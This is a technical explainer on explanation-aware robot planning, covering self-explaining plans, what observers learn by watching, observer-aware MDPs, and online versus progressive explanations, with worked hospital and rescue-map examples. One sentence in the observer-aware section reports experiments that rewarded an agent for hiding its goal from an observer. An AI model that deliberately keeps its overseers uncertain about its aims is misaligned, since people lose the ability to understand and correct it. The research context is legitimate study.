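Sreedharan and colleagues state that the translation is sound and complete. Soundness means that every valid plan for the translated problem gives a valid solution to the original one, obtained by separating the plan's corrections from its ordinary actions. Completeness means that every valid pair of E and π has a matching plan in the translated problem.

For soundness, suppose the plan gives all its corrections at the beginning. The believed facts and the switches then describe M_H + E exactly. The robot can take its first ordinary action only if that action is possible in both M_R and M_H + E. The action then updates the true facts as M_R specifies and the believed facts as M_H + E specifies. The same holds for every later action, so the two sets of facts record the plan's execution in the two models. The finish action is possible only if both sets satisfy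 the goal.

To prove completeness, we turn any valid E and π into a plan for the translated problem. This plan begins with the start action, gives each correction in E, carries out π and finishes. Every action in π is possible in both models when its turn comes, so it is also possible in the translated problem.

The argument for soundness can fail if the robot gives a correction too late. Suppose the human thinks that the path from p1 to p2 is blocked, but also thinks that the robot can drive through debris. The robot moves to p2 and then explains that moving requires a clear path. The translated problem allowed each action when the robot took it, but the move is impossible in M_H + E, where moving requires a clear path from the start. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest requiring the robot to give any explanation about an action before first using that action, which excludes this case. They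 present this requirement as a way to avoid confusing people and to reduce the planner's work, but their theorem, read strictly, seems to need it or something like it.

A planner searching for the lowest-cost valid plan would omit this late correction anyway, because it adds cost and only makes the human stricter. The order matters more once the plan also has to look optimal, because the robot may then have to give corrections that rule out options.

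### What people learn by watching

A robot's ordinary actions can change what an observer believes about the robot's model, just as people sometimes demonstrate a skill instead of describing it first. Sreedharan and colleagues call this change in belief an epistemic side effect.

The main example is a robot that opens a door. The action has a conditional effect, since the door opens only if it is unlocked. Someone who sees it open can work out that it was unlocked. The translation represents this by adding two effects under the same condition, B(the door is open) and B(the door is unlocked).

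Suppose the East corridor in the hospital is clear, but the human still thinks the door is locked. The robot has to open the door, at a cost of 1, before it can go through, at a cost of 3. Without the side effect, the door stays shut in the human's model, so the robot has to explain d first and the total cost is 4 + c. With the side effect, opening the door also corrects the human's belief, and the total cost is 4. When messages have a high cost, the robot in the paper's rescue example does the same, opening and going through a door that the commander thinks is locked without mentioning the lock.

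This works because the robot can try the door whether or not the human thinks it is locked. If "unlocked" were a precondition of opening the door, the translated action would also require B(unlocked), and the robot would have to explain d before trying the door. For the same reason, the robot can't show that North is clear by going that way, even if the human is watching. A plan is valid under the translation only if the human already thinks each action is possible when the robot takes it. To let the robot demonstrate things that people think are impossible, a designer would have to relax this requirement for some actions.

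An observer may also learn more from an action than it was meant to convey. If the hospital robot opens the East door on an errand, the human learns d without being told. A planner that models this side effect can account for it when determining whether to explain b.

Sreedharan and colleagues add that the robot need not explain any effect that the human can see. For example, if the human sees the Fetch robot's torso go down as it tucks its arm, they know that it is now crouched. The 2019 paper also assumes that the human learns the general rule, so the planner can change the switch too. Their textbook makes an exception for people who suspect that the effect is conditional. Someone might think that tucking lowers the torso only when the robot is holding a block, and seeing it happen once would not show them that they are wrong.

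Domain experts can specify other inferences that people are likely to make, or a program can generate them from rules of thumb. Sreedharan and colleagues advise using the door rule only for conditions that the plan has not already involved. Otherwise the robot would expect people to work backwards through everything it had done to infer what must have been true. The robot also has to know what the human can see. The formal definition leaves this out, though the researchers think it would be easy to add if the robot's actions fully determine what the human observes.

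### Planning over beliefs

Expectation-aware planning is a form of epistemic planning, in which actions can change what agents know or believe as well as the physical world. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017) also treats communication as an action, and allows purely physical actions to communicate too, for example by suggesting to another agent what to do next. Epistemic planners either translate the problem into classical planning or search through states of knowledge. Sreedharan and colleagues translate it, using a method based on one that Muise and others published in 2015.

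In its most general form, epistemic planning is undecidable, so no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. Expectation-aware planning avoids this by making several restrictions:

- All communication is public. When the hospital robot explains n, it knows that the human has received the correction.
- Beliefs are only one level deep. The robot keeps track of what the human believes, but not of what the human thinks the robot believes.
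- The human is certain about every fact. If B(North clear) is false, the human believes that North is blocked. They can't be unsure.
- Beliefs are about single facts. The human can't believe that either North or East is blocked without believing which.
- The robot knows everything the human believes.

Together, these let the planner represent the human's beliefs about the state with one extra fact for each original fact. Without them, the planner would need either separate facts for "believes p" and "believes not p", with rules for inferring what else follows from a belief, or a set of possible worlds.

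Some planners drop one or more of these restrictions but do not assign a cost to communication. *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) represents nested beliefs about which plans are still feasible. In its example, the robot can announce that it intends to make coffee only if it believes coffee is still compatible with those plans. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) adds communication to a shared plan when a person's false belief affects the task, and leaves irrelevant false beliefs uncorrected. Belle's logical account of reconciliation leaves costs and optimality to future work.

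Bolander and Grosinger, in *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, use relevance instead of communication cost to decide what to say. In their example, a robot knows that a woman wrongly believes that a salt dispenser contains sugar and that the blue car behind her house is red. If she is about to use the dispenser for her coffee, the robot should correct the first belief. If she isn't having coffee, the correction might seem meddlesome, and the colour of the car may never matter. The robot also has to speak before she tastes the coffee, because afterwards she will already know that the dispenser contains salt.

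To handle such cases, Bolander and Grosinger distinguish what someone now expects of a future situation from what they will believe when they reach it. An announcement is relevant if it corrects a false expectation that could lead to an undesirable outcome. They prove that a program can find a relevant announcement, or show that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the model of possible worlds, though that model may be large. A planner also needs to assign a cost to messages, because relevance does not determine how far a robot should go out of its way to avoid sending one.

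### Priced messages for an uncertain observer

*Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024) assigns a cost to messages but drops the assumption that the observer is certain. Its model extends the observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP), which *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) introduced for communication through behaviour alone. In a Markov decision process, actions have uncertain results, and the agent tries to maximize its expected reward. An OAMDP adds a set of possible "types" of agent, which may differ in their goals, intentions or abilities. The observer assigns a probability to each type and revises it after every action.

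The 2024 extension lets the agent choose both an ordinary action and a message at every step. One of the possible messages is silence. Messages don't change the physical world, but they can cost something, and they change what the observer believes. The reward at each step is

λ × (reward for the task) + (1 − λ) × (reward for the observer's belief),

where λ is between 0 and 1, and the first term includes the cost of the message. If the aim is to be understood, the second term falls as the observer's belief gets further from the truth. Misunderstanding is therefore a cost that the agent can accept, whereas an expectation-aware solution is simply invalid if the human thinks the plan won't work.

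In one example, a robot arm sorts food waste, diapers and water bottles into three bins. The observer knows that the robot puts food waste in the compost, but not whether it understands that diapers belong in the trash and bottles in recycling, so the robot could be any of four types. The arm sometimes drops an item in the wrong bin. If a bottle lands in the trash, the observer can't tell whether the arm slipped or the robot misclassified the bottle. The robot can announce which bin it intends to use, but each announcement has a cost. Announcements are probably worth more when the arm is unreliable, because the robot's behaviour then reveals less about what it understands.

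The observer revises the probability of each type using Bayes' rule. They multiply its prior probability by how likely that type would be to take the observed action and send the observed message, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Miura and Zilberstein assume the observer expects mostly sensible actions, so the better an action serves a type's aims, the more likely the observer thinks that type is to take it. In their experiments, the observer also expects the agent to send a true message 40 per cent of the time, a false one 10 per cent of the time and no message the rest of the time.

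A message therefore shifts the observer's belief without making the observer certain. Suppose an agent in a maze is heading for one of five equally likely goals. Three are green and two are blue, and each is either a square or a circle. The agent can name a colour or a shape. If the goal is green, "green" is one of two true messages, and the agent sends it with a probability of 20 per cent. If the goal is blue, "green" is one of two false messages, and the probability is 5 per cent. After hearing "green", the observer raises the probability of each green goal from 20 to about 29 per cent and lowers that of each blue goal to about 7 per cent. The hospital planner, by contrast, is built on the assumption that one message removes all uncertainty.

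In Miura and Zilberstein's maze example, an agent first moves north-east, which makes two of the five goals unlikely. It then sends "green" and later "square", which leaves one likely goal. They argue that the agent should wait to send "green" because sending it at the beginning would still leave three likely goals. But in their message model, the same path and messages lead to the same final probabilities regardless of order. A better reason to wait may be that the agent's movements could make a message unnecessary.

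Their method could treat the 16 possible models in the hospital as 16 types, but it would have trouble with a human who is completely certain that North is blocked. Such a person gives every type in which North is clear a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero, so no message could change their mind. The designer would have to assume that the person has at least a little doubt. The translation therefore suits someone who is certain but accepts corrections, while the probabilistic model suits someone who is unsure and may not fully believe the robot.

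Planning is also harder in the probabilistic model because rewards depend on the observer's belief, which depends on everything the agent has done so far. Miura and Zilberstein use Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a choice by simulating many possible continuations. In the maze, the agent has nine possible movements and up to five messages, so a simple search has up to 45 combinations to try at each step. Most combinations that include a false message are not worth trying, so they split the choice in two. The search picks a message and then a movement, or the other way round, and rarely returns to a message once it looks bad.

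They tested this on 60 maze problems and 30 recycling problems, with 10,000 simulations per step. Splitting the choice helped most clearly in recycling and made results worse in only a few problems. In half of the maze problems, they rewarded the agent for hiding its goal, so the method can also produce plans that keep an observer uncertain. They did not test it with people, and they call user studies of the observer model an important next step.

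*Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends the 2021 model to observers who cannot see everything, a case that Sreedharan and colleagues left out of their definition. The agent knows what the observer sees and may choose a path where the observer can see it, to help the observer understand the situation better. Because the agent conveys this information through its behaviour, it chooses between paths, not between a path and a message that has its own cost.

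To set a penalty for each message, a designer needs to know how much people learn from it. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) provides some evidence, although its robot announces actions from its plan rather than correcting anyone's model. Participants watched a robot collect two objects and leave through one of three doors, and tried to pick its goal from three options. The plans averaged about nine actions. When the robot chose the most informative actions to announce, participants were right 85 per cent of the time after hearing 20 per cent of the plan, or about two actions.

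## Self-explaining plans that must also look optimal

When a message costs less than 3, the basic translation produces a plan that takes the hospital robot by North and includes only correction n. The human now believes that the plan will work, but also that Middle is clear and costs 5, so they will wonder why the robot took a route that costs 6. Correction m would explain the choice, but it adds cost, so a planner that only has to produce a valid plan will leave it out.

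The same gap appears on the rescue map. The translation produces a plan in which the robot takes its best route and explains only that one passage on it is clear. The commander still expects the robot to use another passage, which is actually blocked. If explaining has any cost above zero, leaving out the correction about the blocked passage lowers the total cost.

*Planning with Explanatory Actions* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of their paper on expectation-aware planning, called a solution complete only if the plan was optimal in both M_R and M_H + E. The later version makes optimality in M_R optional. The plan must still look optimal to the human after the corrections, but it can be a balanced plan with a higher cost to the robot than necessary.

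### Testing each plan before accepting it

A planner that searches for the cheapest plan normally stops when its cheapest remaining candidate reaches the goal. Sreedharan and colleagues add a test at this point:

1. Split the candidate into its ordinary actions, which form a plan π, and its corrections, which form an explanation E.
2. Find C_min(M_H + E), the lowest cost of any plan in the human's corrected model.
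3. Accept the candidate if π has that cost. Otherwise discard it and go on to the next cheapest.

Both models have the same action costs, so the planner does not need to recompute the cost of π in the corrected model. Step 2 takes the most computation because it requires solving another planning problem optimally.

In the hospital, only 6 of the 24 valid solutions pass the test. These are the cheapest solutions that pass or fail for each corridor:

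| Plan and corrections | Total cost | At c = 1 | At c = 4 | Human's cheapest plan | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, {n} | 6 + c | 7 | 10 | Middle, 5 | no |
| North, {n, m} | 6 + 2c | 8 | 14 | North, 6 | yes |
| South, none | 9 | 9 | 9 | Middle, 5 | no |
| South, {m} | 9 + c | 10 | 13 | South, 9 | yes |

At a price of 1, the search discards North with {n} and accepts North with {n, m}, though it may first discard two other plans that also cost 8, North with {n, d} and North with {n, b}. At a price of 4, it discards South with no explanation, then North with {n}, and accepts South with {m}.

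The two acceptable plans have the same total cost at c = 3. MEGA also switches between them at this point, since its threshold was α = 1/3 and c = 1/α. Dividing the total cost by c and subtracting a constant that is the same for every plan gives MEGA's objective.

The number of tests can grow quickly, since ten differences allow 1,024 corrected models, each with its own lowest cost. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that the planner never has to repeat the test for the same set of corrections. If the human learns only from messages, one failure rules out every later plan with that set. The search considers plans in order of total cost, so those plans cost at least as much as the one that failed. For example, once North with {n} has failed, South with {n} must fail too.

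Self-explaining plans fully avoid model-space search, the advantage Sreedharan and colleagues claim for them, only when they have to be valid but not look optimal. With the optimality test, the planner still solves a separate planning problem for each set of corrections it tests. It solves fewer of these problems than a search through every model would, because it tests only sets that come with an executable plan at a low enough total cost.

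Standard search heuristics also help less here. They estimate how much each unfinished plan will still cost. The one used in these experiments, h_max, ignores delete effects and counts only the cost of the hardest single fact still needed. It never overestimates the remaining cost of a valid plan, and this stays true when the plan must also look optimal, because that requirement can't lower the cost. But h_max doesn't guide the planner toward m, which removes a belief that no action or goal needs removed, so the planner reaches m only after exhausting cheaper candidates. The researchers call the goal test a simple first step and suggest designing heuristics that take optimality into account.

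A plan that passes the test looks optimal to someone who reasons perfectly from the corrected model. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people may ask for an explanation because they have the wrong information or because they can't work out what follows from it. Correcting the model addresses only the first problem. For the second, the researchers suggest also simplifying the task, arguing against specific alternatives, or explaining how each step contributes to the goal.

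### A price that guarantees the robot's best plan

Some robots have to follow their optimal plan however long the explanation is. A designer can use the same planner for this by setting the price of communication low enough. The condition depends on δ_min, the smallest positive deviation cost. If all the explanatory actions together cost no more than δ_min, then according to the paper's theorem, the cheapest plan that passes the test has three properties:

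- its ordinary actions form an optimal plan for the robot;
- its corrections form a minimally complete explanation (MCE) of that plan;
- no other optimal plan for the robot has a cheaper MCE.

The reasoning is much the same as for a high α in MEGA. If the robot gives every correction, an optimal plan passes the test and its total cost rises by at most δ_min. A suboptimal plan costs at least δ_min more than an optimal one, even without any explanation. The robot's optimal plans all cost the same, so it chooses the one whose explanation costs least.

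In the hospital, δ_min is 9 − 6 = 3 and the four explanatory actions cost 4c, so the theorem guarantees North for c up to 0.75. The robot keeps choosing North until c reaches 3, so the bound is sufficient but far from necessary. It includes the cost of all four corrections, although North needs only two. Counting just those two would raise the bound to 1.5, and subtracting the cost of the one correction South needs gives the true value of 3. The planner can't use these better figures in advance because it must search to find out which corrections each plan needs.

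The condition should also require the total price to be strictly below δ_min, rather than at most δ_min, because equality can produce a tie. Suppose the hospital had only North and South, and n were the only possible correction, at a price of 3. Going by North and explaining it would cost 9. Going by South, which the human would expect, would also cost 9 without an explanation, so the planner could return either. Each correction's price should also be above zero, since otherwise the planner could return needlessly long explanations.

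Sreedharan and colleagues suggest using the difference between the lowest and second-lowest action costs as a lower bound on δ_min when action costs vary. This bound can be too high. Suppose a robot can reach its goal with one action that costs 5 or with three that cost 2 each. The suggested bound is 5 − 2 = 3, but the plans cost 5 and 6, so the gap is only 1. A safer bound is the largest number that divides every action cost, which is 1 in this case.

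### The door on the rescue map

Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a robot that has to get from point P1 to point P17 while a commander follows it on an outdated map. Most actions cost 10, going through a door costs 20, and clearing rubble costs 50. The commander is wrong about at least three things:

- the passage from P2 to P3 is clear, but the commander thinks it is blocked;
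- the passage from P16 to P17 is blocked, but the commander thinks it is clear;
- a door near P8 is unlocked, but the commander thinks it is locked.

When communication costs 1, the robot corrects the first two beliefs and takes its best route of eight moves. When communication costs 100, it corrects only the belief about P16 and P17. It makes two moves (20), opens the door (10), goes through it (20) and makes five more moves (50), so these actions cost 100 in total.

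| Price of a correction | Best route, two corrections (80 + 2c) | Door route, one correction (100 + c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 101 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 280 | 200 |

The paper gives results only for prices of 1 and 100, but its action costs put the switch at 20. The door route costs 20 more and saves one correction. The theorem would guarantee the best route only up to a price of about 6.7 at most, because there are at least three possible corrections and the door route shows that δ_min can't be more than 20. (The commentary on the door plan places the blocked passage between P15 and P16, but both of the printed action lists place it between P16 and P17.)

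The door route is worth taking only because the commander can see the door open and conclude that it was unlocked. If the robot had to announce this, the door route would need two corrections and cost 100 + 2c, which is always more than the best route costs. At a high enough price, the robot would then have to clear the rubble instead. That route also needs one correction, and its actions must cost at least 100, because otherwise the door route would not look optimal to the commander.

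The optimality test must therefore include what the commander learns by watching. If it used only the spoken correction, the door would still be locked in the commander's model, and the plan would look impossible.

Sreedharan and colleagues did not run a user study of these plans. They argue that earlier studies had already validated the ingredients: explanations, balanced plans, explicable plans and movements that convey information about a robot. The evidence on balanced plans comes from the small study with 27 participants, in which no plan replaced a message with a revealing action. People may not notice an opened door, or may not draw the intended conclusion from it, and the robot would then have saved a message but confused its commander.

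### Penalizing surprise instead of forbidding it

When each correction has a cost of 100, the one remaining correction adds as much to the total as the whole trip through the door. The researchers therefore tried a third version, which penalizes plans that look suboptimal but still allows them. The robot took the same route through the door and said nothing about the blocked passage. The commander can see that this plan works but may think the robot overlooked a better one.

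Sreedharan and colleagues call this "soft explicability". The silent plan costs 100 plus the penalty and the explained one costs 200, so the penalty is at most 100. It corresponds to the cost of remaining surprise in the general objective in their textbook.

To see how this changes the hospital robot's choice, suppose the penalty is w for every unit of cost that the human thinks the robot could have saved:

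| Plan and corrections | Saving the human sees | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| North, {n, m} | 0 | 6 + 2c |
| North, {n} | 1 | 6 + c + w |
| South, {m} | 0 | 9 + c |
| South, none | 4 | 9 + 4w |

If w is 0, the problem is the same as in the basic translation. If w is very large, the robot has to make its plan look optimal, as before. For values in between, the robot can leave a little surprise unexplained.

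With w = 1, the robot goes by North and gives both corrections when c is below 1. When c is between 1 and 6, it still goes by North but gives only n, so the human still thinks Middle would have saved one unit. When c is above 6, it goes by South and gives no corrections. It never chooses South with {m}, because one unit of surprise adds less to the total than three units of extra travel.

Setting w = 4 increases the penalty for surprise, and the robot again chooses the balanced plan for some values of c. It chooses North with {n, m} when c is below 3 and South with {m} when c is between 3 and 16. It gives no explanation only when c is above 16.

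A proportional penalty is one possibility. People might overlook a saving of one unit but object strongly to a saving of four, in which case the penalty should rise more steeply. Using a penalty also doesn't remove the need for the computationally demanding test, because the planner still has to find C_min(M_H + E) to calculate the penalty. It also can't accept the first plan that reaches the goal, since another plan may have a lower total once the penalties are included.

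### Comparison with MEGA

Three of the four researchers who developed self-explaining plans had also designed MEGA, and they criticize it. MEGA-approx, the version they had tested, is incomplete, so it can miss balanced plans, including the one with the lowest cost. The full version avoids this by listing every optimal plan in every model it examines, which may take far too long. In the published abstract, Sreedharan and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, the new method is the first complete solution to planning with differing expectations that can use a classical planning translation.

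The goal test doesn't require a list of optimal plans because it starts with a plan that the robot can carry out. In the earlier example with a fifth corridor, MEGA-approx could miss South with {m} because West, which is actually blocked, looked just as good to the human. The self-explaining planner never proposes West because West's preconditions don't hold. It proposes South with {m} and checks only whether the human can see a plan that costs less than 9, so the tie with West doesn't affect the result.

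MEGA can't account for what people learn by watching. On the rescue map, it would count the unlocked door as a correction the robot has to send, so it would never find the advantage of the door route.

The experiments compared the new method with MEGA-approx on five domains from the International Planning Competition. Each domain had three human models, each paired with five problems, for 15 tests per domain. Each human model differed from the robot's model by ten random changes, or five in Gripper and Driverlog. A correction cost twice as much as an ordinary action, and the robot had to give all its corrections at the beginning.

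| Domain | Differences | Self-explaining: solved | Average time (s) | MEGA-approx: solved | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 10 | 13 of 15 | 569 | 13 of 15 | 2,319 |
| Elevator | 10 | 15 of 15 | 59 | 1 of 15 | 3,382 |
| Gripper | 5 | 5 of 15 | 2,302 | 6 of 15 | 2,094 |
| Driverlog | 5 | 4 of 15 | 2,740 | 2 of 15 | 3,159 |
| Satellite | 10 | 2 of 15 | 3,187 | 0 of 15 | 3,600 |

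The new method solved 39 of the 75 problems and MEGA-approx solved 22. Most of this difference comes from Elevator. In the other four domains combined, the new method solved 24 of 60 problems and MEGA-approx solved 21. The new method was much faster in BlocksWorld, where both solved 13 problems, but it solved only two problems in Satellite.

The reported times need some caution. The preprint reports a 30-minute limit, with unsolved problems counted as 1,800 seconds in the averages. Eight of the ten averages are above 1,800 seconds, which would be impossible under that limit. The figure of 3,600 seconds for Satellite, where MEGA-approx solved nothing, suggests that the real limit was an hour.

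A one-hour time limit fits every row except Gripper, where the unsolved problems alone would bring the averages to 2,400 and 2,160 seconds, more than the table reports. The reported averages would fit if each method had solved one more problem than listed, so this may be a counting error. If the limit was an hour, the new method averaged about 100 seconds on the BlocksWorld problems it solved, and MEGA-approx averaged about 2,100 on those it solved. That is a larger advantage than the overall averages suggest.

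Sreedharan and colleagues attribute the Gripper result to the domain's small number of differences. This is plausible, since five differences give MEGA-approx only 32 possible models to search. But Driverlog also had five differences, and the new method solved more problems there. Too few problems were solved in either domain to tell how much the number of differences matters.

The researchers' solutions are guaranteed never to cost more than those of MEGA-approx. The researchers say their solutions are guaranteed to cost less, but MEGA-approx may also find the best solution. The paper reports no solution costs, so it is unclear how often the faster method also gave a better plan.

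MEGA still has the practical advantage that one search works for every α, whereas the goal-test search finds the best solution only for the trade-off it was given. If that trade-off changes, the self-explaining planner has to search again, although it could save time by storing the lowest cost it has found for each set of corrections.

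## When to explain: before, during or after execution

The self-explaining planner adds c to a plan's total for each correction, no matter when the robot gives it. North with {n, m} therefore has a total of 6 + 2c even if the human doesn't hear m until the robot has reached the ward. But the timing matters to the human, who would then have watched the whole trip believing that Middle was the better route.

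### Plans that people approve, watch or question

Sreedharan and colleagues distinguish plans that the robot proposes from plans that the human watches, in the real world or in a simulation. People can also question a plan after the robot has finished. The robot can leave different things unsaid in each case.

When the robot proposes a plan, the human has only a list of actions to judge it by. Nothing has happened yet for them to learn from, so the robot has to give every correction the plan needs before they decide.

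If the human watches the robot execute the plan, epistemic side effects (what the human learns from seeing the actions) can replace some of the corrections. The robot on the rescue map doesn't have to mention that the door is unlocked, but it would have to if it were only proposing that route.

Someone who questions a plan after execution may need even less explanation. A person who saw the hospital robot arrive by North already knows that North was clear. If they ask why it didn't go by Middle, m is a sufficient answer, and if nobody asks, the robot gives no corrections. But the person may have been puzzled throughout the trip, and it is too late for them to object. People often ask each other about past actions. In *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action*, Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues (2024) studied the messages of human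 teams in a simulated emergency and found that most explanation-related messages sought clarification of decisions or actions taken.

MEGA, the planner of Chakraborti and colleagues, produces its explanation before anyone asks for one. Its objective measures the explanation only by its number of corrections and doesn't determine when the robot should give each one.

### Explaining an action before its first use

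Sreedharan and colleagues suggest a restriction for self-explaining plans: any explanation about an action should come before the action's first use. One purpose of this is to avoid confusion. Suppose the Fetch robot tucks its arm, drives off and only then explains that tucking also lowers its torso. The human has to think back over what they saw and work out that the robot was crouched all along.

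The other is to reduce branching, the number of options that the planner has to consider at each step. A correction has the same cost in every position, so the planner can't use cost to choose between positions. In a ten-action plan that first uses the relevant action at step 3, the correction could go in 11 places without the restriction but only 3 with it. For two such corrections, the number of combinations falls from 121 to 9.

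This restriction doesn't determine when the hospital robot should give m, because the robot never goes by Middle and so m has no first use to precede. Correction n has to come early anyway, because the translation doesn't let the robot go by North until the human believes North is clear. Giving every correction at the beginning avoids the problem but may leave people with a lot to remember.

### Spreading an explanation over the plan

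*Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) proposes giving each part of an explanation when the human needs it. In its example, a voice assistant helps Mark get ready for work. When the assistant suggests instant coffee, it tells him he has run out of coffee beans. When it suggests a light breakfast, it mentions his early meeting, and when it is time to call a taxi, it tells him his car has broken down.

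To see how this works in the hospital, suppose that North and South share their first stretch, which leads from the storeroom to a junction. That stretch costs 2, and from there North costs another 4 and South another 7, so the totals are still 6 and 9. Middle and East leave the storeroom by other exits. The robot gives m at the start and n at the junction:

| Moment | Corrections heard | What the human expects | Robot's next action |
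|---|---|---|---|
| In the storeroom | none | Middle, 5 | waits |
| In the storeroom | m | junction, then South, 9 | drives to the junction |
| At the junction | m | South, 7 more | waits |
| At the junction | m, n | North, 4 more | goes by North |

Each time the robot moves, the human expects that move. If the robot gave n first, the human would still expect Middle, and the drive to the junction would look like a mistake.

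Between the two corrections, the human wrongly believes that South is the only way to the ward. The balanced plan, South with {m}, relies on the same false belief, but here the belief lasts only until the junction. That could still cause trouble if a nurse goes to meet the robot at the end of the South corridor. Mark might have a similar complaint, since a taxi can take a while to arrive and he would probably have liked to know about the car sooner. Online explanation ensures that the robot's actions make sense, but it doesn't account for whether the human could have used a fact earlier.

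If the human is watching through the robot's camera, they may see at the junction that North is clear. The robot can then leave out n, and the total cost falls to 6 + c. The balanced plan stops working, because the human would also see North on the way to South.

### Three versions of online explanation

An online explanation is a series of pairs ⟨e_k, t_k⟩, where each part e_k is a set of corrections that the robot gives just before action t_k. In the example, the pairs are ⟨{m}, 1⟩ and ⟨{n}, 2⟩. Let E_k be all the corrections in the first k parts. Zakershahrak and colleagues define three versions, with different conditions on the parts.

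**Plan prefix (OEG-PP).** Before each new part of the explanation, the human's optimal plan in M_H + E_{k−1} must begin with the same t_k − 1 actions as the robot's plan. After the last part, the two plans must be identical. Earlier actions should therefore never stop making sense to the human.

The difficulty is that a later correction can undermine an earlier one. To prevent this, the exact method works backwards from the robot's model:

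1. Find the first action, t, at which the human's expected plan differs from the robot's.
2. Find the largest set of errors that the robot can leave uncorrected for now. The human's plan must match the robot's up to and including t, whichever of these errors the robot corrects later.
3. Give all the other corrections just before t.
4. Repeat with the human's updated model until the plans are the same.

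This is the search for a minimally monotonic explanation (MME), applied only to the beginning of the plan. In the hospital, the robot can leave out n and d at the start, but not b, because a human who later learned d would think the robot should have gone by East. The robot therefore gives {m, b} in the storeroom and {n} at the junction, which together are the MME for North.

Because this search is slow, the researchers implemented a forward version that looks for the smallest next part and backtracks if a later part spoils an earlier one. In the hospital it finds {m} and then {n}, which together are the minimally complete explanation (MCE). The robot still has to work out all the parts before it sets off, even though it gives them along the way.

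**Next action (OEG-NA).** The human's plan has to match the robot's only between one part of the explanation and the next. This version assumes that people busy with a demanding task don't reconsider what the robot has already done. Zakershahrak and colleagues see the first two versions as opposite extremes and expect that something in between may work best.

**Any prefix (OEG-AP).** The other two versions assume that the human has only one optimal plan in mind. OEG-AP allows for several and requires only that one of them begin with the same actions as the robot's plan. To check this without listing every optimal plan, the planner uses the human's model to find the lowest cost of any plan and the lowest cost of a plan that begins with those actions. If the two costs are equal, a matching optimal plan exists.

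The paper tries to force the robot's actions into the second problem by giving each action a marker as an effect and making that marker a precondition of the next action. As printed, this still allows plans that skip those actions. A working version would also have to make the last marker part of the goal and a precondition of every action outside the required beginning.

### Results from planning problems and a rover study

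The researchers compared the three versions with an MCE on five rover problems and five bartending problems. Times are in seconds.

| Method | Rover: total corrections | Rover: time | Barman: total corrections | Barman: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan prefix | 3–6 | 9–55 | 5 | 36–78 |
| Next action | 7–8 | 18–107 | 5 | 33–69 |
| Any prefix | 2–5 | 2–50 | 2–4 | 9–24 |
| MCE | 3–6 | 29–314 | 5 | 39–180 |

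The online parts averaged between 1.0 and 1.7 corrections, so the human had much less to take in at once. The online methods were also usually faster, which Zakershahrak and colleagues attribute to the smaller search left after the robot has given some corrections.

In all ten problems, the any-prefix method needed fewer corrections than the MCE. That should be impossible if the MCE is the shortest explanation that makes the robot's plan optimal for the human, because the any-prefix method ends with an explanation that also does this. The MCE baseline seems to have required the human's planner to return the robot's own plan rather than any plan with the same cost, so it was longer than a true MCE.

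For the human study, the researchers recruited 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 30 for each of five ways of explaining. Participants supervised a simulated Mars rover and had to decide whether each of its 30 actions was questionable. Two of the actions were random and actually questionable. The introduction left out some facts about the rover, such as its limited storage and its need to calibrate its camera before taking a picture. Participants also worked on three spatial puzzles at the same time.

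Two of the five groups received an MCE. One group heard it all at the start, and the other heard it in randomly chosen parts, spread evenly over the plan. The results for the 94 valid responses were:

| Explanation | Total corrections | Actions questioned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCE at the start | 5 | 7.3 | 80% |
| MCE in random parts | 5 | 8.8 | 75% |
| Plan prefix | 6 | 5.3 | 86% |
| Next action | 5 | 5.3 | 85% |
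| Any prefix | 3 | 4.9 | 87% |

The online methods did better than the MCEs on both measures (p < 0.001) and did not differ significantly from one another. Participants also reported a lower workload with online explanations (p = 0.0068) on the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a standard workload questionnaire.

The advantage most likely comes from the timing of each part, because a correction that arrives after the action it explains can't help someone who has already judged that action. The advantage isn't simply due to giving people less information, since the plan-prefix group received more corrections than either MCE group. Breaking the explanation up doesn't account for it either, since giving it in random parts was significantly worse than giving one explanation at the start.

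Zakershahrak and colleagues take the smaller number of questioned actions as a sign of greater trust, but people may simply have found an action easier to judge when they had recently heard the relevant fact. Uneven exclusions probably don't explain the result, because the 56 participants excluded for failing to identify the two random actions included between 10 and 12 from each group.

### The order of the parts

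Order can matter even when the robot gives the whole explanation at once. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) illustrates this with two friends. Amy suggests a trip to the outlet shops. Monica replies that her car is ready, that the rain will soon stop and, finally, that the shops are closed for a holiday, which Amy would rather have heard first.

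A *progressive explanation* is a complete explanation in the order that minimizes the sum of the changes from one step to the next. The paper considers four ways to measure a change:

- the difference in cost between the human's optimal plans before and after the correction;
- the square of that difference;
- the number of edits that turn one plan into the other;
- the square of that number.

Squaring penalizes large jumps, so it favours explanations that change the human's expectations gradually. In the example, the shopping trip costs Amy 5, or 1 with the car and good weather. Going to the park costs 10, or 9 with both. In Monica's order, the cost of Amy's best plan goes from 5 to 1 and then to 9, a total change of 12. If Monica starts with the holiday, it goes from 5 to 10 and then to 9, a total change of 6.

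The hospital robot needs opposite orders for a progressive explanation and an online one. If it gives n and then m, the cost of the human's expected plan goes 5, 5, 6, a total change of 1. If it gives m first, the cost goes 5, 9, 6, a total change of 7. The robot should therefore begin with n if it explains everything in the storeroom, but it has to begin with m if it saves a correction for the junction.

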